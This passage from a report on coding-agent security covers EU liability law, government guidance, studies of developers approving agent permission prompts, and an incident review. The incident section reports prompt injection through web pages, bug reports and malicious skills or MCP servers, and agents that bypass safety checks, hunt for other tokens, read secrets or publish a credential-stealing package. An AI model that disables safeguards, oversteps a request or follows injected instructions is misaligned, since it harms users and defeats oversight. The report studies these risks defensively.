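| Who enforces it | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Injured individuals, in national courts |
| Free and open-source software | Outside the Act unless somebody supplies it commercially; lighter duties for organisations that support such projects | Outside the Directive if developed or supplied outside a commercial activity |
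| A professional developer's lost data | No compensation scheme | Not covered |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to supply its product in a "secure by default configuration" where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes the requirement relevant, unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. The manufacturer must also limit the ways an attacker can get in, provide security updates, and report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities due within 24 hours.

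The Act doesn't specify whether a coding agent with its sandbox off is secure by default, so technical standards and regulators will have to settle that. But the manufacturer must assess risks from reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, and it is easy to foresee that people will press Enter at a dialog without reading it. The Act also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A vendor can still argue that a user's consent removes the weakness, but its published threat model would not bind a regulator.

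The Product Liability Directive offers limited help to a working developer. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. A developer may have a claim if a defective agent deletes their family photographs, but if it deletes a client's customer records, neither the developer nor the client has a claim under the Directive. Leaking a password doesn't count as destroying or corrupting data, and a purely financial loss doesn't qualify by itself.

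Where the Directive applies, a vendor cannot exclude liability in its terms. A freelancer with a professional loss has to rely on the contract or national law, and so may face the caps described above. The Directive also largely does not protect the data of self-employed developers, who have the least help with security.

### What official guidance recommends

Government guidance mostly supports putting more of the work on vendors and organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the US agencies CISA and NSA and cyber security agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its design advice is mainly for the companies that develop agents, and its advice on deployment and daily operation is for vendors and operators. It recommends that agents stop and ask a person when uncertain, keep detailed logs by default, and be unable to change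 their own privileges.

It also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In practice, however, about half of the agent users in Wu and colleagues' survey already worked with sensitive data.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in its post *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the post to 20 August 2026 and describes it as interim advice until formal guidance is ready. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the NCSC's advice that agents should always run in a sandbox, with the network closed by default where possible. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, with credentials that expire as soon as is practical.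 A named person or group should be responsible for a higher-risk agent, and somebody should always be able to stop it immediately.

The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access at the lowest to no outside connection and a locally hosted model at the highest. Claude Code and Copilot CLI would sit at the lowest level by default, because their commands can reach any address unless the user turns on a sandbox. Codex blocks network access for its commands but normally uses a model on OpenAI's servers, so it would not reach the highest level.

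Some of the NCSC's advice suits a single developer well. Turner reports that it suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are available to watch, before letting agents work overnight, and repeating important limits in long tasks in case the agent loses them when it shortens the conversation. Other parts assume a staff, since one person can hardly be the named owner, the live monitor and the incident team while also writing the software.

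The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the case for secure defaults before coding agents were common. Its 2022 *Secure Software Development Framework* recommends that software producers ship products with secure settings by default, so that customers don't unknowingly install software with weak security. The framework makes it harder for vendors to argue that secure defaults are an unusual demand, though it isn't legally binding on the general market.

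Not all official advice puts technical limits first. In *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, ICAEW, the accountancy body, says an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute treats human vigilance as more important than technical barriers when agents are more capable. ICAEW recommends training suited to each employee's role. Training may well help people who configure agents, but it seems less likely to help people judge permission prompts, given how few dangerous commands the professional testers in Anthropic's study blocked.

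Data protection law may add further duties. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ran a call for evidence on how businesses control agents, and it closed on 20 November 2026. Heaton says a business is responsible for what its agents do with personal data, and recommends using the call's six themes as a checklist. A call for evidence creates no new rules, but a freelancer who keeps a client's customer records on a laptop already has legal duties towards the people whose data it is.

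### The cost of shifting the burden

More liability could hurt small makers most. A large vendor can hire lawyers, buy insurance and spread the expense over millions of subscriptions, while a three-person company with a new editor may not be able to. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* accepts that liability creates barriers to entry, but notes that scholars expect the AI industry to produce natural monopolies anyway. That may be true of companies that train the largest models, but it's a poor reason to accept those barriers for the many small firms and volunteers who make plugins and MCP servers.

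Part of Calabresi's argument also does not hold for free software, because a maker that charges nothing cannot spread losses through its prices. The EU's exemptions protect volunteers from bills they could never pay, but they leave a user harmed by a volunteer's plugin with nobody to claim from under those laws. One solution would be to place more of the duty on the marketplace that lists the plugin, which is often run by a large company and can check for malicious code whether or not the plugin is free.

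Safeguards can also slow people down, and a scanner that mistakes test data for passwords will soon annoy everyone who uses it. If an employer restricts the approved agent too much, a developer may do the work with a personal account on a private laptop, where the company's settings don't apply. The better protections avoid most of this disruption by acting rarely. Push protection, for example, is less disruptive than a mandatory review of every agent command because it interrupts only people who seem to be uploading a secret.

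Some developers will defeat any safeguard, and it would be unfair to make the vendor pay for all the resulting losses. Full compensation might also make people more careless with passwords and backups. The cheapest cost avoider test can shift the burden to users who know the risk and take control. For example, a developer who reads a clear warning and then turns on bypass mode where the agent can reach a folder of production passwords was in the best position to prevent the resulting harm.

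But if most users dismiss a warning, the vendor can measure that and choose a safer default for everyone, which no single user can do.

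## Do developers check what they approve?

Anthropic has published data on how its users answer permission prompts, and several groups of researchers have asked developers about it. The results matter most to two of the four views. If developers read each request and refuse the bad ones, a vendor can fairly treat an approval as the user's decision. If they mostly don't, the case for giving that job to an automated reviewer is much stronger.

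### What 203 developers reported

Wu and colleagues recruited agent users over five weeks in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants could earn $6.

Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise unusable, including five in which the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. They then removed 251 that were completed too quickly. Completion times among the social media respondents formed two groups, divided at about 13 minutes, and the faster group had probably not read the questions. Finally, they inspected 38 suspicious responses by hand and removed seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

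Paid online surveys now attract bots, so this kind of screening is hard to avoid, but the results depend on it. The speed limit alone removed two-thirds of the social media responses that had passed the first checks, but none from Prolific. Reassuringly, the main results were in the same direction in both groups. The respondents were volunteers, 64% lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code, so they don't represent developers in general.

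The survey asked how often people approved each of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of the respondents, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The 64% is high partly because it counts anyone who gave at least one such answer, which would include a developer who often approves web requests without close review but reads every deletion.

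Developers who reviewed code carefully did not seem to bring the same care to approving actions. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The sample is too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Unlike a diff, which developers can review when they have time, a permission prompt interrupts other work and requires them to predict what an action will do.

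Developers who inspected diffs were a partial exception. They were less likely to approve unread requests for four kinds of sensitive action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may just be more likely to inspect diffs.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate by being more careful in other ways. More autonomy went with more unread approvals in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110. Since only 20% of all respondents logged or audited agent actions, the approval prompt was probably the last check on any action that left no trace in the code.

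These findings are all self-reported, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. But an unread approval can be sensible when the command is familiar, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. They didn't ask about allow rules, so a developer who had allowed every shell command in advance could truthfully report few unread approvals, because they would have seen few prompts.

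### Developers who had heard of incidents

Nearly three-quarters of the respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Of these 147 developers, 103 (70%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 20 of the 46 (43%) who reported no such knowledge.

Wu and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a habit are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. For developers who knew of an incident, the odds are 103 divided by 44, or about 2.3, and for the others they are 20 divided by 26, or about 0.8. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 3, and Wu and colleagues report 3.02 from a slightly different calculation. The first group was about 1.6 times as likely to have the habit (70% versus 43%), not three times as likely. The 95% confidence interval runs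 from 1.46 to 6.38, so the link could be modest or very strong. The interval is wide mainly because the comparison group has only 46 people.

This link does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. People who use agents heavily hear more about what goes wrong and also face more prompts. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited, the ratio fell only to 2.76. But these measures of use are rough, since one daily user may see five prompts and another two hundred. Carelessness could also be the cause, since approving something carelessly is one way to learn about an incident. And people who know the risks may be more willing to admit their own careless habits.

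The result suggests that knowing about the risks isn't enough to make people check, and so does a second finding. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unread approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action, so developers don't seem to relax only when little is at stake.

### What Anthropic's percentages count

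Usage data avoid the problem of self-report, but each of Anthropic's figures is a share of something different.

| Figure | Share of what | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts | How many of the requests deserved a refusal |
| 39% rejected | Plans that Claude Code presented for approval | Whether users saw a danger or wanted a different design |
| 62% | Users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | How many did only the second, perhaps once |
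| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | How many people started them, and how many were in a container |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had manually created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026 | How much each rule allowed |

Users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject permission prompts, so they don't approve everything Claude Code shows them. A plan is written in ordinary language and describes how the work will be done, which is what the developer cares about most. But plans are also more likely to need changing, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for another approach, so the difference doesn't show that developers should have refused more commands.

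The 62% includes both developers who once clicked "don't ask again" for the command that runs the tests and developers who have used bypass mode for months.

The 25% figure is better evidence of habits, but it is a share of sessions, and a few heavy users can account for many of them. If one developer starts 30 sessions in bypass mode and ten others start nine each in Manual mode, a quarter of the sessions are in bypass mode but only one developer in eleven uses it. Some of the sessions behind the 25% figure may also have run in a container with nothing valuable inside.

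These figures cover behavior before auto mode became the default. Developers who keep that setting see far fewer prompts, and nobody has yet published data on whether they read the remaining ones more carefully.

### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

An interpreter runs programs written in a particular language, as `python` does for Python and `node` does for JavaScript. If a developer saves an allow rule for `python` so that the agent can run one script, the rule covers every Python program the agent might write. Such a program could delete a folder, read a key, contact a server or start any other command on the machine.

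The interpreter rule therefore undermines most of the developer's other choices. An agent that still has to ask before using the delete command can delete the same files from a Python program without asking. This doesn't require bad intent, because agents routinely look for another method when one is blocked, and an interpreter rule nearly always gives them one. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

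Anthropic reports that 5% "allow any shell command outright" and that another 43% have interpreter rules that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of the 49.5% who had made a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who had made a rule had allowed practically any shell command. If they cover only those who had made a rule, about 24% of active users had done so. Either way, Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

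Developers don't always write these rules themselves. According to UpGuard (2026), a company that sells security risk software, Claude Code offers to save a rule after repeated approvals, and the proposed rule can cover a command with any arguments. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, concludes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". The developer immediately gets fewer interruptions but has no occasion to notice what else the rule permits.

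### What 18,470 settings files contain

UpGuard also looked at the rules themselves. In January 2026 it published an analysis of 18,470 different Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories, each holding the permissions somebody had saved for one project. It treated a rule as a serious risk if it let the agent run arbitrary code, delete files, use the network freely or publish code without asking.

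| Command allowed without a prompt | Share of files | Why UpGuard considers it risky |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | It searches for files but can also start other commands |
| `rm` | 22.2% | It deletes files permanently |
| `curl` | 21.3% | It can download harmful code or upload secrets |
| `git push` | 19.7% | It publishes changes that nobody has reviewed |
| `python` or `python3` | 14.5% | It runs any Python program |
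| `node` | 14.4% | It runs any JavaScript program |
| `bash` | 2.6% | It runs any shell command |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule of any kind. The rules in the last three rows appeared in at most 31.5% of files, which is the total if no file had more than one of them. That fits the lower reading of Anthropic's ambiguous percentages better, although UpGuard counted projects rather than people and did so some months earlier.

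UpGuard itself blurs that difference. Its report describes the 4,101 files that allow `rm` as 4,101 users, and in a February press release UpGuard (2026) described them as "1 in 5 developers" who had granted "unrestricted workstation access". A developer with ten public projects might have ten such files, and permission to delete files is not unrestricted access. The press release also advertises a product that looks for this kind of misconfiguration.

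Public files may also make developers look less careful than they are. Developers normally keep this file out of shared repositories, so the sample consists of people who forgot to exclude it or saw no reason to. UpGuard presumes that they published the files because the files held no credentials, though a saved command can contain a password. Hobby projects and beginners are probably overrepresented, and private company repositories are missing. Developers who answer every prompt individually may have no such file to publish.

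UpGuard's sample may also miss some of the least cautious users, because people who always use bypass mode have little reason to save rules. The sample also excludes personal settings, where developers can put rules that apply to all their projects, so the 1.1% probably understates how many developers have set a deny rule somewhere.

Even so, the files record what people did rather than what they said they did. They also show a weakness that approval rates can't, which is that a saved rule approves requests the developer hasn't seen yet. A developer might read the first twenty `python` commands carefully, save a rule, and never check another. UpGuard points out that the rule then stays in the settings until somebody removes it.

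### Knowing about security and acting on it

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers say about security with what they do. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched 14 of them complete a coding task with Gemini CLI. One task was to build a profile-update feature for a website. None of the tasks mentioned security, but each gave the developer a reason to think about it.

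Developers who had described security weaknesses in the interview minutes earlier didn't raise them with the agent. Bappy and colleagues report that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although one passage of the paper says that 12 of the 14 didn't. Only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One saw that any user could change anyone else's profile, and the other asked the agent after the work was finished whether any security concerns remained. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would notice.

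This study is indirect evidence about permission prompts, because it was mainly about generated code. It is useful because the researchers observed the gap between knowledge and behaviour instead of relying on what people remembered. But the sample was small, the participants had at most five years of experience, and nothing real was at stake. One participant was satisfied with the agent's output in the session but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it at work.

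Some participants had worked out their own protections. One had taken away his agent's permission to write files after it kept making changes he didn't want. Another realised during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer, and said he would stop it at any sign of a script he hadn't asked for. They had started doing a security operator's job without guidance from their employers, and only after something had surprised or annoyed them.

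### Fatigue and selective attention

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners on how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with some overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time. Asked more generally, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which suggests that some people count skimming as close attention.

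In interviews, practitioners described how checking declines. One worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike. "After that, I stopped caring," the practitioner said. Another still reads and answers each request and calls it "exhausting". A third, with three hours left before a deadline, expects to test the result and ship it without reading anything.

The same people check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and it matches the lower rate of unread approvals for secrets in Wu and colleagues' survey. It fails when a dangerous request looks harmless, such as a request to run a script like `./reset-db.sh`.

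Some developers respond to fatigue by turning off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of its 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions run without prompts. The figures show that automatic approval is a common factor when harm occurs, but not how often it causes harm, because people write such reports when something has gone wrong.

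A more favourable explanation is that people stop answering prompts because they oversee the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving actions in advance. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% likewise said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary.

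This probably describes many experienced developers fairly well, but for security, watching is a poor substitute for approval. Developers most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which is soon enough to stop a bad design but often too late to stop a leak. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was an unusually keen user and may have been bold from the start.

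### Whether a careful developer would also approve 97%

The most natural defence of developers is that they should approve nearly everything agents ask for because nearly all of it is harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%.

If users went from catching every dangerous request to catching none, the approval rate could rise only by the share of requests that are dangerous. That share appears to be small. In a sample of almost a million agent actions, Anthropic's model classified 0.8% as irreversible, and many irreversible actions, such as sending a customer an email, are fine. The sample came from Anthropic's public API rather than from Claude Code, so it is only a rough guide. But if the true share is anywhere near that low, most of the 3% of prompts that users refuse can't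 be dangerous. They are more likely to be commands that would have taken the work in the wrong direction.

The 97% is therefore almost useless as evidence of carelessness. Experiments are more informative, because the researchers know which requests people should have refused.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions. They approved 94% of the actions the task required but only 40% of the actions that went beyond it. People who clicked without reading would have approved both kinds at the same rate. Participants were also stricter about more serious oversteps. While 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, only 21% allowed a public post announcing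 that the user was away.

People can evidently check what they approve when there are few requests and each describes its consequences in plain language. Coding agents seldom meet either condition. Anthropic's professional testers, who answered command prompts in long sessions, stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. This low rate can't be explained by most requests being harmless, because it counts only dangerous commands.

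The belief that most requests are harmless doesn't easily explain the broad allow rules either. Someone who holds it has a good reason to save a rule for running the tests, but not one that allows any Python program. Broad rules make more sense on isolated machines, and 82% of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. Neither Anthropic nor UpGuard reports how many of the broad rules were on such machines.

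Choosing to be asked for approval isn't evidence of care either. A second group in Yan's experiment wrote their own rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 81% of them. When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, a higher share than the group that had to answer every request. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because this group's rules determined which actions they were asked about. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Wu and colleagues' finding that 63% of respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions, since that figure doesn't show what they did when prompted.

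The evidence so far favours the first view on plans and on short, clear requests, and the second view on dangerous commands in long sessions. Anthropic could settle more of the question by taking a random sample of prompts from real Manual mode sessions, grading how dangerous each command was, and publishing how often users approved the dangerous ones. Unlike the testers, those users would have had their own files at stake.

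### Inattention or missing information

Someone may approve a harmful command because they didn't read the prompt or because the prompt didn't tell them enough. The remedy depends on which it is. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who were not specifically developers. Each used one of four kinds of prompt to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, so nothing in the request revealed the problem.

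| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

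Harmful approvals fell by more than half between the first row and the last. Extra text would have made no difference if people weren't reading. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the further gain from arranging it better could have been due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory. Half the requests their participants saw were harmful, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than a developer who might see one harmful request in a month.

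But better prompts take longer to read. At these speeds, a developer who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on the short kind and 55 minutes on the most informative kind. Few would keep that up, and the habits that the surveys describe would soon return, so the number of prompts has to fall as well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that running commands in a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. That would leave 16 of the hundred, which would take about nine minutes to answer in their most informative form. Approvals would then be much better evidence that the developer had made a decision than most are now, although people in the experiment still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

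## What has gone wrong on developers' machines?

Experiments show how often people approve harmful requests, but not how often such requests come up in ordinary work or how much damage follows. Incident reports are the main evidence on both, and they fall into four kinds:

- **The agent exceeds the request.** It is trying to help, but it does something the user didn't want.
- **Hostile content redirects the agent.** An attacker's text makes it work for somebody else.
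- **The developer installs something malicious**, such as a plugin, a skill or a package.
- **Malware uses an agent that is already installed**, for example to start itself again or to find more secrets.

Some reports describe actual losses, while others describe researchers showing that a loss was possible. A demonstration is good evidence that a product has a flaw but weak evidence that the flaw has hurt anyone.

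### When the agent exceeds the request

Anthropic logs cases in which agents misbehave inside the company, and it published several when it introduced auto mode. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deleted branches from the shared repository whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database.

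These incidents were real, but the known damage was limited. The token went to the company's own systems. Anthropic describes the database changes only as attempts and doesn't say whether anyone recovered the branches. Anthropic blames the model for being "overeager", but in the disputes over trust dialogs it held that the user had consented.

Some overeager actions look like ordinary persistence. One agent hit a login error and searched settings files for another token instead of asking for help. Another failed a safety check while trying to deploy code, then tried again with the check turned off. Anthropic distinguishes this behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. Clearer instructions may restrain an overeager agent, but they do less for one that mistakes a shared database for a test copy, because it could break the user's limits by accident.

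In a more recent case, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *I leaked secrets* that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all the computer's environment variables, the named values that programs look up when they start, and exposed secrets that included live production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

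The headline says that the agent "confessed", but a model's account of its own past actions is weaker evidence than a log of them. The word "leak" doesn't mean that a stranger has the password, but an agent sends what it reads to the model provider, so a developer should replace any live password it has read. The ten sessions are perhaps the most useful detail, because a warning typed into one session usually doesn't carry over to the next. The developer has to save it as a rule or, better, move the passwords.

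### When hostile content redirects the agent

Many of the best-known cases of prompt injection are demonstrations, including the Copilot CLI leak that GitHub declined to treat as a vulnerability. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) describes more demonstrations, published in November. Researchers found flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. A malicious page could steal credentials, open local files and get an agent to turn off its own safeguards.

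Developers have little reason to expect this, because an ordinary browser stops web pages from accessing the files on a laptop. People have relied on that protection for decades when visiting unfamiliar sites, and a developer who opens a page in a coding tool would assume it still applies.

Specialists can also miss such problems. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security showed how he had taken secrets from the code repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that the companies' agents were running with default configurations. In Anthropic's case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, text in a bug report could expose arbitrary files along with GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic issued several patches before it registered the flaw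 publicly.

This was a demonstration on automated build servers rather than laptops. But the users were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the agents, and if they didn't see the danger in their own settings, vendors could hardly have expected a freelancer to. eSecurity Planet adds that the vendors shipped similar defaults to their customers.

Planted instructions have also reached the public through an official product. In 2025, a hacker altered Amazon's extension for its Q coding assistant, adding instructions to wipe users' files and disrupt their cloud systems. Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, reports that the altered version passed Amazon's verification and stayed available for two days. Amazon said it had mitigated the attempt and "no customer resources were impacted". The hacker reportedly wanted to expose Amazon's poor security rather than do damage, so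 customers may have been lucky. They could not have detected the change from the extension's name or publisher.

The clearest case with a real victim comes from Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises Mandiant's September report on an attack against a software provider. An attacker took control of an active coding assistant session, and the assistant then recommended a malicious package. After the package was installed, the attacker stole GitHub tokens, repository secrets and source code, and a worm spread through about 100 of the provider's internal repositories. The worm also infected a package that the provider published, which led to a second infection.

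A permission prompt would probably have done little here, because the user would have seen a request to install a package that their assistant had just recommended. Trent advises companies to route installations through an internal server or limit them to a list of approved packages. The employer is better placed to do this than a developer who is trying to finish a task.

### When the developer installs something malicious

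Zak Cole, a core developer of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, lost the contents of his crypto wallet in 2025 after installing a malicious extension that posed as one for Cursor. Lazzaro points out that this could have happened with any malicious software. The agent made no bad decision, but the attacker used interest in coding agents to disguise the malware. Cole might have caught the fake by checking its publisher, although his case shows that expertise doesn't reliably protect developers.

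Attackers also target skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Trent describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed many malicious skills on a marketplace. The skills included instructions for agents to install a program that looked for browser passwords, SSH keys and crypto wallets.

Estimates of how common such skills are depend heavily on what researchers count. Trent cites a Snyk study in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical security issue, and a later analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about 0.16%. The samples differed, and Snyk's critical issues included carelessly exposed secrets as well as malware. A developer choosing a skill at random is much more likely to get a badly made one than a malicious one.

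The agent may offer little protection once a malicious skill is installed. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports a laboratory test of 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time against Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time against Qwen Code. These rates don't measure how many developers install such files, but they suggest that checking skills before installation matters a great deal.

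A developer can check the name of a package carefully and still install malware, because the genuine package may itself be compromised. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes a case from October in which one version of a genuine package on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, contained a worm that stole credentials.

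Marketplaces try to address this problem by pinning each plugin to one exact version that someone has reviewed. In September 2026, Air Security revealed a flaw called Plugin4Shell that defeated this protection in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents could install code that differed from the reviewed version and still report success (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Only someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit the flaw, but the user didn't have to make any mistake. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could have become harmful at its next update.

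Air had built test attacks in May and reported the flaw in June. The published evidence comes from these tests and includes no reports of actual losses. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the flaw became public, and Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Gemini CLI's trust dialog had given users more information than its rivals' dialogs did, but those users had to switch to another product.

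*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) quotes Air's conclusion that "Doing the right thing does not protect you." The flaw was entirely in the agents' software, and developers who chose only reviewed plugins had already done what careful users are supposed to do. Turning off automatic plugin updates would have reduced their exposure to altered plugins, but developers who also turned off updates for the agent would have waited longer for the fix.

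One malicious package came from an AI model rather than a human attacker. Trent recounts Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet during a cybersecurity evaluation because the test's isolation had failed. The model published a package with code to steal credentials, assuming it was still in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and credentials from it gave access to further systems. The Python Package Index removed the package. Anthropic was responsible for keeping the test isolated, and the people who ran the package had no part in that.

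### When malware uses an agent that is already there

In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says developers download these packages hundreds of millions of times a week in total. The worm stole cloud credentials, SSH keys and stored logins for AI coding tools, and it used stolen publishing tokens to infect more packages.

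The worm had real victims, but their number is uncertain. Unit 42 saw it running in 10 environments and found 453 public repositories, across five accounts, that matched the way it stored stolen data. Those repositories were gone by the time Unit 42 published. The download figure shows how far the worm could have spread, and the 10 environments are only those one security company could see.

ChainDrop also added itself to the start-up settings of infected projects, so that it would run again when a developer opened the folder in VS Code or started a session in Claude Code. In the version Unit 42 analysed, only the VS Code route reached the worm's main program, and the attackers' attempt to use Claude Code failed. It would therefore be wrong to count every ChainDrop infection as harm done through a coding agent.

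On 8 July, npm made installation safer for everyone by no longer running packages' installation scripts by default (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026, *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier*). Less than a month later, a worm that was probably ChainDrop was also using the settings of editors and agents. npm's change had made installation scripts harder to exploit, so attackers looked for another product that still ran a stranger's code automatically. The companies that make editors and agents can now decide whether to make their own defaults safer. TrustFall had already raised a similar problem with MCP servers in May.

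dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026) reports that in October a worm called Testmetest took control of 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners, and that it could start through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) traces the campaign to stolen developer credentials.

Somebody who downloaded one of the 42 repositories could have known where it came from and been reassured, because the owner was genuine. This is a problem for the view that users should decide what to trust because they know a project's source. Heaton advises developers to review changes to an agent's settings as carefully as changes to code. This would help colleagues who see the change before they accept it, but not someone who first opens the project after its settings have been altered.

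Other malware has made more direct use of agents. Endor Labs describes malicious packages that added a hostile MCP server to Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants, then used prompt injection to mislead them. CyberInsider counted at least 19 of these packages, some of which imitated Claude Code. npm no longer carries the known packages. In October, The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reported that packages from a fake start-up programme redirected agents' requests to the attackers' services. The attackers could have received any code and secrets in those requests.

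Protections around the agent have limited value in cases like these. If a developer installs the package in an ordinary terminal, the malware runs with the developer's rights and can read an SSH key without using the agent. A sandbox helps when the agent installs the package, because the malware then starts inside the sandbox.

### What incident lists cannot show

No incident list includes the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. If developers ran 20 million agent sessions a day and one in a million ended in a serious deletion, there would be 20 deletions a day, or 7,300 a year, and the press might cover ten of them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a short list of disasters is compatible with both a very low risk per session and thousands of victims.

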